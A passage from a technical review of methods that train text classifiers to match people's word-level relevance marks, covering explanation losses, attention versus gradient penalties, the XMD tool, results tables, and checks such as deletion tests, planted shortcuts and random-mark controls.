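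Some attributions always add up to 1, so two marked words cannot both reach a target of 1. In such cases, Ferreira and colleagues divide the target among the marked words, giving two words 0.5 each.

Both kinds of error push the score for "truly" down, although the person may just not have bothered to mark it. *ER-Test* includes a looser measure, the order loss, which requires only that every marked word score at least as high as the highest-scoring unmarked one. For this review the order loss is (0.2 / 0.5 − 1)², or 0.36, and it falls to zero once "superb" scores as high as "film", even if the score for "truly" doesn't change. *ER-Test* compared six measures of distance and found that the best one depended on the task.

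The loss is different again when people mark only irrelevant words. If someone strikes out "film", which has an attribution of 0.5, and marks nothing else, the squared penalty is 0.5², or 0.25, and it applies only to that word. Where attributions must add up to 1, lowering the attribution of "film" raises that of other words, but the penalty doesn't prevent the increase from going to "a" instead of "superb".

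### From pictures to toxic comments

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) used gradients as attributions and penalised them only for irrelevant inputs. An irrelevant word's gradient should be close to zero, but a relevant word's can also be small, and nobody can say in advance how large it should be.

Their main tests used pictures and tables of measurements. One used handwritten digits with the same kind of misleading patch that Teso and Kersting later added to pictures of clothing. The network was 55% accurate on the test pictures, where the shade of the patch was random. With a penalty on the patches, it did about as well as a network trained on digits without patches, which reached 96%.

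Ross and colleagues compared explanations on newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, but did not collect marks on the posts. A gradient explanation took about half a millisecond on a laptop, and a LIME explanation took 2.6 seconds. Speed matters because the network's attributions change during training, so the program has to recalculate them constantly. In one pass through 1,000 posts, computing the explanations would take half a second with gradients and 43 minutes with LIME.

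They also suggested a way to search for shortcuts without any marks. The program trains a network, treats the inputs that network relied on most as irrelevant, and trains another network that has to find different evidence. A person then chooses among the networks. On the newsgroup posts, successive networks relied on different words and mostly stayed accurate on the training data, but their accuracy on the test data was unstable.

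Liu and Avci (2019) applied the penalty to text in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*. They trained a convolutional network on 95,692 Wikipedia comments, about 10% of them toxic. The network gave "I am gay" a 91.5% chance of being toxic and "I am straight" 8.5%. They then listed words for identity groups, gave each a target attribution of 0, and left all other words out of the penalty. After training with the penalty, the network gave both sentences about a 14% chance of being toxic.

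They also tested the classifiers on made-up sentences that differed only in the group they mentioned. The AUC in the table is the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic sentence above a random harmless one. The gap is the sum of the absolute differences between each identity word's false-alarm rate and the overall rate.

| Correction | F1 on Wikipedia comments | AUC on made-up sentences | False-alarm gap |
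|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.728 | 0.885 | 2.77 |
| Replace every identity word with the same token | 0.607 | 0.930 | 0.00 |
| Explanation loss | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.01 |
| Explanation loss added to a trained network | 0.720 | 0.925 | 0.00 |

Replacing the words closed the gap but made the classifier worse, much as deleting a useful word does. The explanation loss closed the gap without lowering F1. In the last row, two more passes through the data closed the gap, which is useful to anyone who already has a classifier.

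Liu and Avci also tried the opposite correction, giving swear words and insults a target of 1. This helped a lot when they trained the network on only 1% or 5% of the training comments, and helped less as they added more. But with so little data, a rule that flagged any comment containing a listed word did better than either network, so the rule is a better first choice for a developer with a good list and few labels.

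### Attention or gradients

The attribution has to be quick to calculate, and it must be possible to work out how changing the network's parameters would change it. Most researchers use gradients or attention. In networks such as BERT, each layer updates the numbers representing a token by taking a weighted average over the tokens in the text. These weights are called attention, and training the network to concentrate them on the marked words is called attention supervision.

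Supervising attention takes less computation because the network calculates attention anyway. Kamp and colleagues found that it did not change the running time. Liu and Avci used integrated gradients with 50 steps, which raised the training time from 1 minute to 30 minutes. Cutting the steps to 10 reduced it to 6 minutes.

Ferreira and colleagues compared three attributions in networks trained on short film reviews: attention in the last layer, rollout (which combines attention across all the layers), and each word's gradient multiplied by its input. The table gives average F1 over 15 training runs.

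| Attribution in the penalty | Same source | Longer film reviews | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Last-layer attention | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Attention rollout | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 84.2 |
| Gradient times input | 94.1 | 91.1 | 94.7 | 91.3 | 84.3 |

None of the penalties helped on reviews from the same source as the training data, but all of them helped slightly on reviews from other sources, and the attention penalty did best overall. Much of the gain came from avoiding bad training runs. On the longer film reviews, the penalty on last-layer attention reduced the standard deviation between runs from 4.4 points to 2.4. A developer could get part of this benefit by training several networks and discarding the poor ones, but would need labelled texts from another source to identify them.

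Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, also found small differences. They trained on English posts and on posts mixing Hindi and English, using attention, two gradient methods and LIME in turn. Depending on the method, F1 went from 0.82 to between 0.82 and 0.84 on the English posts, and from 0.83 to 0.84 or 0.85 on the mixed ones. Attention matched the best result on both sets. They tested only on posts from the collections they trained on, where Ferreira and colleagues found no gain, so gains this small could easily be chance.

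A network has many sets of attention weights, and the developer has to choose which to supervise. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* supervises one set, in the eighth layer of BERT, and reports that the choice of set within the upper half of the network makes little difference.

*X-MuTeST* supervises attention in two stages, first with people's marks as targets and then with the words its own explanation method scores highest, usually five per text. The second stage needs no more annotation, but if a shortcut is among those words, training will reinforce it.

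### How strong to make the penalty

Published values of λ range from less than 1 to 1,000,000. They can't be compared between studies because the size of the explanation loss depends on the attribution and on whether the program averages or adds up the errors. Ross and colleagues used 1,000 in most experiments, and Liu and Avci used 100,000 for toxic words and 1,000,000 for identity words.

Liu and Avci, as well as Qureshi and colleagues, chose λ by trying several values and keeping the one that scored best on held-back texts. But if those texts contain the same shortcut as the training texts, the best-scoring value may be too small to remove it. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ until the two parts of the total loss are about equal. For the review of the "superb" film, λ would be 0.22 / 0.40, or about 0.6. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but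 with a much larger λ the network's predictions were no better than random guesses.

Attention supervision seems less sensitive to the choice of λ. In the hate speech study that supervised a single set of attention weights, raising λ from 0 to 100 increased a measure of agreement with people's marks from 0.02 to 0.57 and barely changed F1. The researchers chose a λ of 10, which gave an F1 of 0.68.

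They describe a trade-off between better explanations and fairness, because their network was worse than earlier ones at separating toxic from harmless posts that mention identity groups (0.71 against 0.76 for ordinary BERT). However, their network scored between 0.71 and 0.72 on this measure at every value of λ, including zero, so the lower score probably comes from some other difference in how they trained it.

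Forcing close agreement with the marks can seriously hurt performance when other attributions are used. Ferreira and colleagues also trained networks while keeping the explanation loss near its minimum. Average F1 on the longer film reviews fell from 91.0 to 75.8 with gradients and to 89.6 with rollout. Both also did worse on reviews from the training source. Networks trained with last-layer attention lost almost nothing, perhaps because a network can satisfy that penalty without changing which words it relies on.

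### One text or every text

A mark can set a word's target in one text or in every text that contains it. Marking a word in every text takes much less work, because one click on a model-wide list can produce thousands of targets. Model-wide marks suit words that should never count, such as "Posting" in a message header. But Liu and Avci acknowledge that their classifier also ignores an identity word when someone uses it as an insult. Ross and colleagues avoided model-wide marks because a network can use the same input differently in different cases.

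Marks on single texts avoid this problem, but they may be too rare to affect training. Networks learn from small batches of examples, and if few examples have marks, most batches contain none. In a test with small coloured pictures, Ross and colleagues needed about 1,000 marked pictures to switch a network from one rule to another. When they put some marked pictures in every batch, 50 in total were enough. A developer with a few dozen marked texts should also include some in every batch.

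### XMD, from click to retrained model

*XMD* combines these steps in one program. The developer supplies a trained network and its training texts, and the program uses gradients to score every word. In the paper's example, a hateful 12-word post calls for the deportation of Muslims, and the word "muslims" scores 0.75. When the user clicks the word and chooses "remove", its target score becomes 0, while the other 11 words keep their current scores as targets. Choosing "add" would set the target to 1.

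When the user has finished clicking, the program retrains the network on the sum of the two losses (equivalent to λ = 1) and offers the new version for download. The single click on "muslims" adds a mean squared error of 0.75² / 12, or about 0.05. Because the program averages over all the words, the same click in a 120-word post would add only a tenth as much, so long texts may need a larger λ.

The program shows individual texts only when the network has labeled them correctly. The scores explain the label the network chose, while the user's feedback concerns the right label, so comparing them makes sense only when the two labels match. Users can still correct words behind a wrong prediction through the model-wide list, where removing a word affects every label.

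Two graduate students took about 60 seconds per text when using the program and about 110 seconds when marking relevant words from scratch. But the accuracy results come from simulated feedback. For film reviews, existing rationales replaced a user's clicks.

| Explanation loss | Short film reviews (same source) | Amazon | Yelp | Longer film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 89.1% | 89.0% | 82.0% |
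| Squared error | 94.7% | 88.4% | 91.8% | 94.5% |
| Absolute error | 94.0% | 92.3% | 94.4% | 94.0% |

The abstract mentions improvements of up to 18%, but the largest in the results is from 82.0% to 94.5%, a gain of 12.5 points or 15%. Even that is probably too optimistic. *ER-Test* and Ferreira and colleagues used the same kind of network and the same two sets of film reviews. On the longer reviews, training with marks raised the score from 89.8 to 95.5 in *ER-Test* and from 91.0 to 93.1 in Ferreira and colleagues' study. The scores in the three studies are therefore similar with marks and differ mainly without them. The gain of about 2 points that Ferreira and colleagues found is the most reliable because it comes from 15 runs.

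For hate speech, the simulated user removed a list of identity words wherever they appeared. The researchers applied the penalty to texts the network had classified correctly, to those it had misclassified, or to all of them.

| Texts penalised | Loss | Same source | HatEval | Gab | Latent Hatred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 89.5% | 88.2% | 64.5% | 67.2% |
| Correct | Squared | 89.2% | 90.1% | 62.3% | 67.9% |
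| Correct | Absolute | 89.1% | 90.1% | 59.3% | 64.9% |
| Wrong | Squared | 88.9% | 86.3% | 67.9% | 70.3% |
| Wrong | Absolute | 89.3% | 88.8% | 64.2% | 67.6% |
| All | Squared | 90.0% | 88.4% | 63.8% | 67.0% |
| All | Absolute | 89.7% | 86.9% | 66.5% | 70.2% |

No version improved accuracy on all three outside sources. The best version, which used squared error on wrong predictions, raised average accuracy across the three by about 1.5 points. A developer with texts from only one outside source could easily pick a version that does worse everywhere else.

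### How often attention supervision helps

Kamp and colleagues ran the broadest test, with four networks of 110 to 160 million parameters and 14 versions of six tasks. They supervised attention in the last layer, gave both training losses equal weight, and trained each network three times with marks and three times without. In the table, a gain is consistent if the whole 95% interval for the change in F1 is above zero. Consistent losses, counted from their published intervals, are those where the whole interval is below zero.

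| Network | Tasks with a higher average F1 (of 14) | Consistent gains | Consistent losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Pythia | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| ModernBERT | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 | 0 | 1 |

Attention supervision produced a consistent gain in 10 of 56 cases and a consistent loss in 6. Kamp and colleagues urge caution about intervals based on three runs, but the results don't support using attention supervision by default.

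Marks helped BERT most when it had to decide whether sentences on topics absent from the training data contained an argument. F1 rose by 14%, from 0.69 to about 0.79. On familiar topics it rose by only 1%, from 0.81 to 0.82, so marks closed most of the gap between familiar and new topics. This fits the idea that marks teach a network to rely less on the vocabulary of particular subjects, but the other three networks all did worse on the new topics with marks than without.

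The largest gain overall was 22%, for ModernBERT on hate speech. Its score rose from 0.50 to 0.61, still below the 0.66 that BERT scored without any marks. As with the film reviews, a large gain may mainly reflect a poor starting point, and switching to BERT would have helped more.

Attention supervision also did poorly in the cancer pathology study. A developer should therefore always train a second version without marks for comparison, using the same settings and several random starts, and keep the marks only if they improve results on texts from another source.

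### Large language models

There is much less evidence on large language models, and most of it concerns written reasons or highlights made by a program. The closest results for human marks come from Pythia and GPT-Neo, which, like most large models, process text from left to right. Their tokens cannot attend to later tokens, which limits how closely attention can follow marks. Together, the two networks had three consistent gains in 28 comparisons. Each is about one-fiftieth the size of a model with 7 billion parameters, so larger models might respond differently.

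**Fine-tuning.** An explanation loss requires access to a model's internal calculations, so it is possible with open models but not with those available only through a company's service. Kamp and colleagues cite work by Sean Xie and colleagues that trained the attention of the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to produce more faithful explanations, but it did not use people's marks.

A developer could also train a model to write out the relevant words along with the label, which doesn't require access to the model's attention. Shi and colleagues' experiments with written reasons suggest calculating the losses for the label and the words separately, as in their most successful method, and having the model give the label first. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 88.5 when it learned and gave only labels, but at most 82.0 when it wrote a reason before the label.

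**Putting marked words in the prompt** works with any model, including those available only through a company's service. Kamp and colleagues cite two studies, led by Satyapriya Krishna and Milan Bhan, in which language models improved when the prompt included words that an attribution method picked out as important. Those words reflect what some model already relied on, so they could include shortcuts. Words marked by people might work better, but the two studies don't test that.

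Nobody has marked the new texts the model has to classify, so the developer can instead mark a few worked examples in the prompt, or turn the marks into a general instruction, such as to ignore message headers. An instruction can also state exceptions, which a word mark can't. To test whether the marks themselves help, the developer should compare the prompt with one that has the same examples and labels but no marks.

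**Steering attention.** A developer with an open model could also increase its attention to chosen words while it classifies a text, without any training. This too requires marks on every new text, so in practice a word list or another model would have to supply them. A word list would mark a word the same way in a header as in a sentence about communion, and a model that can reliably mark the right words could probably classify the text itself.

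## Checking that the correction worked

A developer who looks at the explanations again after retraining can't tell from them alone whether the network now uses different words. An explanation loss trains the network to give "Posting" less attribution and the words people marked as relevant more, so seeing that change shows only that training lowered the penalty.

### How the explanation can change without the classifier

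Each layer of a network such as BERT mixes information between tokens, so by the last layer the numbers at one word's position may mostly hold information about another word. Suppose a person marked "atheist" as relevant in a post and struck out "Posting". An early layer fills the position of "atheist" with 10% information from "atheist" and 90% from "Posting". The last layer then puts all its attention on that position.

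| | "atheist" | "Posting" |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in the last layer | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Share traced back through both layers | 0.10 | 0.90 |

A penalty on last-layer attention would be zero here, even though the prediction still depends mostly on "Posting". Attention rollout gives a result close to the second row, so a penalty on rollout can't reach zero unless the early layer changes too.

Ferreira and colleagues looked for this problem in their networks trained on short film reviews. They penalised one attribution at a time, then measured how well several attributions agreed with the marks. Their agreement score is the chance, in percent, that an attribution ranks a random marked word above a random unmarked one, so guessing would score 50. Two of the attributions, ALTI and DecompX, trace each word's contribution through the whole network. The researchers never used either in training,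 and both did well in their tests of faithfulness.

The last column below is the average of the F1 scores they report for four outside sources.

| Training | Last-layer attention | Rollout | Gradient times input | ALTI | DecompX | F1 on other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 90.1 |
| Penalty on last-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 91.0 |
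| Penalty on rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 90.9 |
| Penalty on gradient times input | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 58.0 | 90.4 |
| Forced agreement, last-layer attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 89.8 |
| Forced agreement, rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 88.1 |
| Forced agreement, gradient times input | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 61.3 | 82.0 |

The penalty on last-layer attention raised the attention's agreement with the marks from 35.6 to 78.6, but agreement for DecompX went from 58.5 to 58.4, and agreement for rollout and the gradient scores didn't change either. ALTI's agreement rose by 5.5 points, so there may have been some real change, but when the researchers checked each layer, they found better agreement only in the last one. The penalty had changed the last layer's attention while leaving the way the network made its predictions much the same.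 The pattern was the same on 50 Yelp reviews, where agreement rose from 51.9 to 69.7 for last-layer attention and fell slightly for rollout and gradients.

The penalties on rollout and gradients had little effect even on the attributions they targeted. Training had to balance the penalty against the classification loss, and the researchers chose their settings based on the classification loss. The rollout penalty ended at 0.064, twice the 0.032 a network reached when trained on the penalty alone.

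The rows for forced agreement come from the networks that had to keep the penalty near its minimum. With rollout, this raised agreement on every attribution, including DecompX (from 58.5 to 76.9). These networks did rely more on the marked words, but they were worse classifiers. F1 fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on reviews from the training source, and it also fell on all four outside sources.

### Where the out-of-domain gains came from

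The ordinary penalties raised average F1 on other sources a little. With the rollout penalty, F1 rose from 90.1 to 90.9, but agreement with the marks barely changed under any attribution method. Most of that gain must therefore have come from something other than the network learning to rely on the words people marked, which is the usual explanation. Much of the gain came from avoiding bad training runs, so the extra penalty may simply have made training steadier.

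Ferreira and colleagues also compared individual training runs and found that networks that agreed more with the marks did no better on other sources, whether the researchers measured agreement on the training source or on the outside reviews. F1 on the training source didn't predict F1 elsewhere either, so picking the best network requires labelled texts from another source.

This is the most careful study of the question, but it covers only sentiment and only one pretrained model. A program derived its training marks from sentiment labels that people had given to individual phrases, not from reasons that people had highlighted. The program marked many words; the same method marked 46% of the tokens in the version of these reviews that Kamp and colleagues used. Forcing a network to match such broad marks might do more harm than forcing it to match a few well-chosen ones. The Yelp marks came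 from a language model, with corrections by the researchers.

Ferreira and colleagues think other tasks are unlikely to give different results. They seem right that networks would get around the penalty on other tasks too, because any network that mixes information between tokens can do so. It is less certain that relying more on marked words always makes a classifier worse.

### Explain the new model by a different method

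The first check is to explain the corrected classifier with a method that was not used to train it. If the struck-out words still score highly, the penalty may have improved only the attribution it targeted.

An experiment with pictures suggests that this check can also raise false alarms. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) used the handwritten digits with a misleading patch in the corner. They corrected networks in several ways and measured how much of the patch each explanation highlighted. Grad-CAM, one of the explanation methods, scores regions of a picture.

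| Training | Accuracy with random patches | Patch highlighted by gradients | By Grad-CAM | By LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9% | 23.1% | 38.7% | 59.8% |
| Penalty on gradients | 98.8% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 97.4% | 11.9% | 1.5% | 33.3% |
| Both penalties | 98.1% | 0.0% | 3.1% | 29.6% |
| Reward for using the digit | 96.6% | 21.9% | 46.8% | 53.8% |

Each penalty worked best when measured with its own attribution method, and LIME highlighted about a third of the patch whichever penalty the researchers used. They conclude that the networks still rely on the wrong reasons. But the network with the gradient penalty was 98.8% accurate when the patches were random, the same as a network trained without patches, so it can't have depended on them much. The comparison also doesn't include explanation scores for the network trained without patches, so readers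 can't tell how much of a patch LIME highlights when a network ignores it.

The disagreement is even clearer in the last row, where rewarding the network for using the digit itself raised accuracy by almost 18 points, but the explanations highlighted the patch about as much as before. When explanations and accuracy disagree, the developer has to test what the classifier does.

### Delete the words people struck out

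A developer can delete a struck-out word from test texts and see how far the probability of the predicted class falls, before and after the correction. With made-up figures for posts that contain "Posting", the result might look like this:

| Average fall in probability | Original classifier | Corrected classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "Posting" | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Delete a random word | 0.02 | 0.02 |

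The corrected classifier now treats "Posting" much like any other word. The second row is needed because deleting any word can change the classifier's output, and some texts are more sensitive to deletions than others.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, show that a deletion test can mislead without a comparison to deleting random words. They tested whether an attribution was faithful by deleting the words it scored highest. For a classifier trained on Yelp reviews and an attribution method called DeepLift, the effect of deletion, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.16 on other Yelp reviews and 0.21 and 0.23 on two sets of film reviews. Deleting random words had effects of 0.12, 0.17 and 0.19 on the same three sets, so the difference from random was 0.04 each time. Without that comparison, the explanations would have seemed more faithful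 on the film reviews, which were unfamiliar to the classifier.

A classifier may use "Host" instead when "Posting" is missing, so the developer should delete the struck-out words separately and then all together, and compare the results with those from deleting the same number of random words.

Removing words can damage a sentence, and the damage itself may confuse the classifier. Replacing the words with a blank token doesn't seem to help, since Kamp and colleagues got similar scores from blanking words and from removing them. Ravuru and Srivastava's rewriting test avoids this problem by removing a cue while keeping the sentence readable.

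The opposite test keeps only the words people marked as relevant and measures how far the probability of the right label falls. Kamp and colleagues found no significant relation between the test's results and the gain from training on the marks, though they had only six tasks to compare. The classifier was more often right on texts with a large fall, partly because a probability has to start high to fall far.

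### Change the source, or plant a shortcut

Deletion tests cover only the words someone struck out. An out-of-domain test can also expose shortcuts nobody noticed if they are specific to the training source, but not if the test source shares them. For example, if parents write favourable reviews of both clothes and toys, "my 3 year old" will look like good evidence of a favourable review in both.

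Testing on one outside source isn't enough, because the measured benefit of the marks can differ from one source to another. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, trained BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Using people's written explanations for about 550,000 sentence pairs, they trained the network's attention towards the words that occurred in those explanations. Accuracy rose by 0.8 and 0.9 points on two sets of pairs from other sources and by 1.6 points on a set designed to defeat superficial rules. On a fourth set, made deliberately difficult, it fell by 0.4 points, though that could be chance.

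A developer who plants a shortcut in the training data knows exactly what the correction should remove. The developer could, for example, add a meaningless word to 90% of the favourable training reviews and 10% of the unfavourable ones. People mark explanations from the resulting classifier, and the developer uses their marks to correct it, then tests it on reviews that contain the word at random. A classifier trained without the planted word shows the best result to expect.

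Planting a shortcut can reveal that a correction method doesn't work at all. Friedrich and colleagues repeated their experiment with pictures of clothing. A network trained without patches was 89.1% accurate, and one that had learned the shortcut was 58.3% accurate. The gradient penalty brought accuracy back to 89.4%. Rewarding the network for using the clothing itself, which had worked well on the digits, left accuracy at 58.2%. This is one method on one set of pictures, but it is a reason to doubt that marking relevant words will remove a shortcut as reliably as marking the shortcut as irrelevant.

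The published tests described here of correcting planted shortcuts all used pictures. A planted word is also easier to spot than most real shortcuts, so successfully correcting for one shows that the method can work, but doesn't show that people have found what is wrong with a particular classifier.

### Compare with random marks and with more labels

Even a real gain may have nothing to do with which words people chose. To find out, Stacey and colleagues shuffled the marks within each sentence and trained again, which kept the number of marked words the same. These are average accuracies, over 25 training runs for the first and last rows:

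| Training | Same source | Harder pairs from that source |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 89.77% | 79.36% |
| Shuffled marks | 89.50% | 78.84% |
| Real marks | 90.17% | 80.15% |

Shuffled marks made the network slightly worse than no marks, so the gain from real marks didn't come merely from putting some pressure on its attention. A developer also needs the result without marks to measure the benefit of collecting them. The network did 0.67 points better with real marks than with shuffled ones, but only 0.40 points better than with no marks.

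Shuffling is a fairly weak control because many shuffled marks land on punctuation and words like "the". Real marks could do better just by steering the network away from those. Choosing the random marks only from nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs would be a harder test. Because the penalty was on last-layer attention, the experiment doesn't show whether the network came to rely more on the marked words. It does show that the choice of marked words mattered, unlike the Portuguese experiment by Muscato and colleagues, where random words did just as well.

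The remaining comparison is between marking words and spending the same effort on collecting more labels. It matters even to someone who mainly wants better explanations. In the cancer pathology study, Metzner and colleagues found that extra labelled reports could also produce a high overlap between the words the model attended to and the words specialists had highlighted, though the overlap was only medium for the part of the model that weighs phrases.

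| Check | What it rules out | Studies that included it |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution method not used in training | A change confined to the penalised attribution | Ferreira and colleagues; Friedrich and colleagues (pictures) |
| Deleting or swapping struck-out words | Continued reliance on those words | Liu and Avci, by swapping identity words |
| Out-of-domain test | A gain that depends on quirks of the training source | Ribeiro and colleagues; Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues; *ER-Test*; *XMD*; Ferreira and colleagues; Stacey and colleagues; Kamp and colleagues (new topics) |
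| Planted shortcut | A method that can't remove even a known shortcut | Ross and colleagues; Teso and Kersting; Friedrich and colleagues (all pictures) |
| Random marks | A gain that any marks would have produced | Stacey and colleagues; Muscato and colleagues |
| Labels for the same effort | A gain that labelling would have matched | Settles; Hancock and colleagues; Yao and colleagues |

No study appears in more than two rows. A developer with little time should start with the out-of-domain test and the deletion test, because neither needs further training.

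### Small fixes that don't add up

Another risk of correcting a classifier one word at a time is that each change can look like an improvement while the changes together don't improve the classifier. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, asked 25 people with machine learning experience to improve a classifier of film reviews. Each person's classifier learned from 400 reviews and started with about 6,460 words and short phrases. The program showed the person 56 of these, one at a time, with examples of each in use and the F1 the classifier would have with and without it. The person kept or removed the word or phrase, and the program retrained the classifier.

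The program calculated those scores on 100 reviews set aside for the purpose (the development set). The results looked different on a separate test set of 2,500 reviews, which didn't influence anyone's choices.

| Average F1 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Development set | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| Test set | 0.774 | 0.763 |

The average score rose by four points on the development set, though participants' scores went up and down along the way. It did not rise on the test set of new reviews. Wu and colleagues write in their discussion that the participants made the classifiers worse, but the fall on the test set was not statistically significant (p = 0.230), so it is safer to conclude that about 17 minutes of work per person did not improve the classifiers.

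The scores were probably too noisy to guide anyone. If F1 varies about as much as accuracy does, a score near 0.77 measured on 100 reviews has a standard error of about 0.04. That is about as large as the average difference in score between keeping and removing a word, which was between 0.04 and 0.05. People also relied less on the scores than on their own sense of whether a word was positive or negative. They removed 28 words on average, and only about half of those had scores that favored removal.

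Wu and colleagues then simulated users who followed the scores, their knowledge of words, or a mixture, in 97,200 runs on film reviews, tweets and emails. Choosing words helped slightly with 500 labelled texts, made no clear difference with 1,000 and did harm with 5,000. This fits earlier evidence that word feedback is most useful when labels are scarce. The simulated users could only add, remove or replace words and phrases, so the result may not apply to methods that treat a mark as a suggestion.

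A developer should keep one set of labelled texts for checking progress and another for a single comparison at the end. It also helps to count both the predictions that a round of marking corrects and those it breaks, because a round that corrects 20 and breaks 18 has changed the classifier a great deal for a net gain of two. Users' impressions can't replace these counts, since users may see improvement in a classifier that hasn't changed.

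### Better explanations of much the same classifier

Some training makes explanations more convincing without improving the predictions much. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, compared two networks trained on the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had annotated. Both gave each sentence a weight before classifying the review, but one learned the weights from rationales and the other learned them without rationales. Crowd workers then saw the three sentences with the largest weights from each network and chose the set that better supported the label.

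They preferred the network trained on rationales for 43% of the reviews and the other network for 20%, and found them equal for the remaining 36%. The network trained on rationales was 90.0% accurate, against 88.5% for the other, but that is a difference of three reviews out of 200, and the figures come from the best of several training runs. The experiment is good evidence that training on rationales improves a network's explanations, but there is almost no evidence here that it improves classification.

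The workers judged only reviews that both networks had classified correctly. Going by the published figures, both networks misclassified nine reviews. Strout and colleagues noticed that the network trained on rationales tended to highlight sentences supporting its wrong answer in these reviews, while the other network more often highlighted sentences supporting the right one. Nine reviews are too few to establish a pattern, but if it holds more widely, it would matter to anyone using explanations to catch mistakes.

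Training on marks may reduce accuracy. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) found that training on people's marks made attention more plausible, but that specific instructions to annotators might make classification worse.

The method that Mihaila proposed in 2026 can't improve the classifier, BERT, because it leaves BERT unchanged. A small separate network takes BERT's attention as input and learns to predict which words people would mark. On each of three tasks, this network matched people's marks better than 13 existing explanation methods, even though it had trained only on the other two tasks. Its F1 was 0.40 on film reviews, 0.47 on hate speech and 0.47 on ungrammatical sentences. On the ungrammatical sentences, random marking scored 0.39, which was also better than all 13 existing methods.

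Such a tool may be useful for showing readers the evidence for a label, but it is a poor choice for finding a classifier's faults because it learns to highlight what people consider relevant. Nobody would mark "Posting" as a reason to call a post atheist, so the better the tool imitates people, the less likely it is to show that the classifier is using that word.
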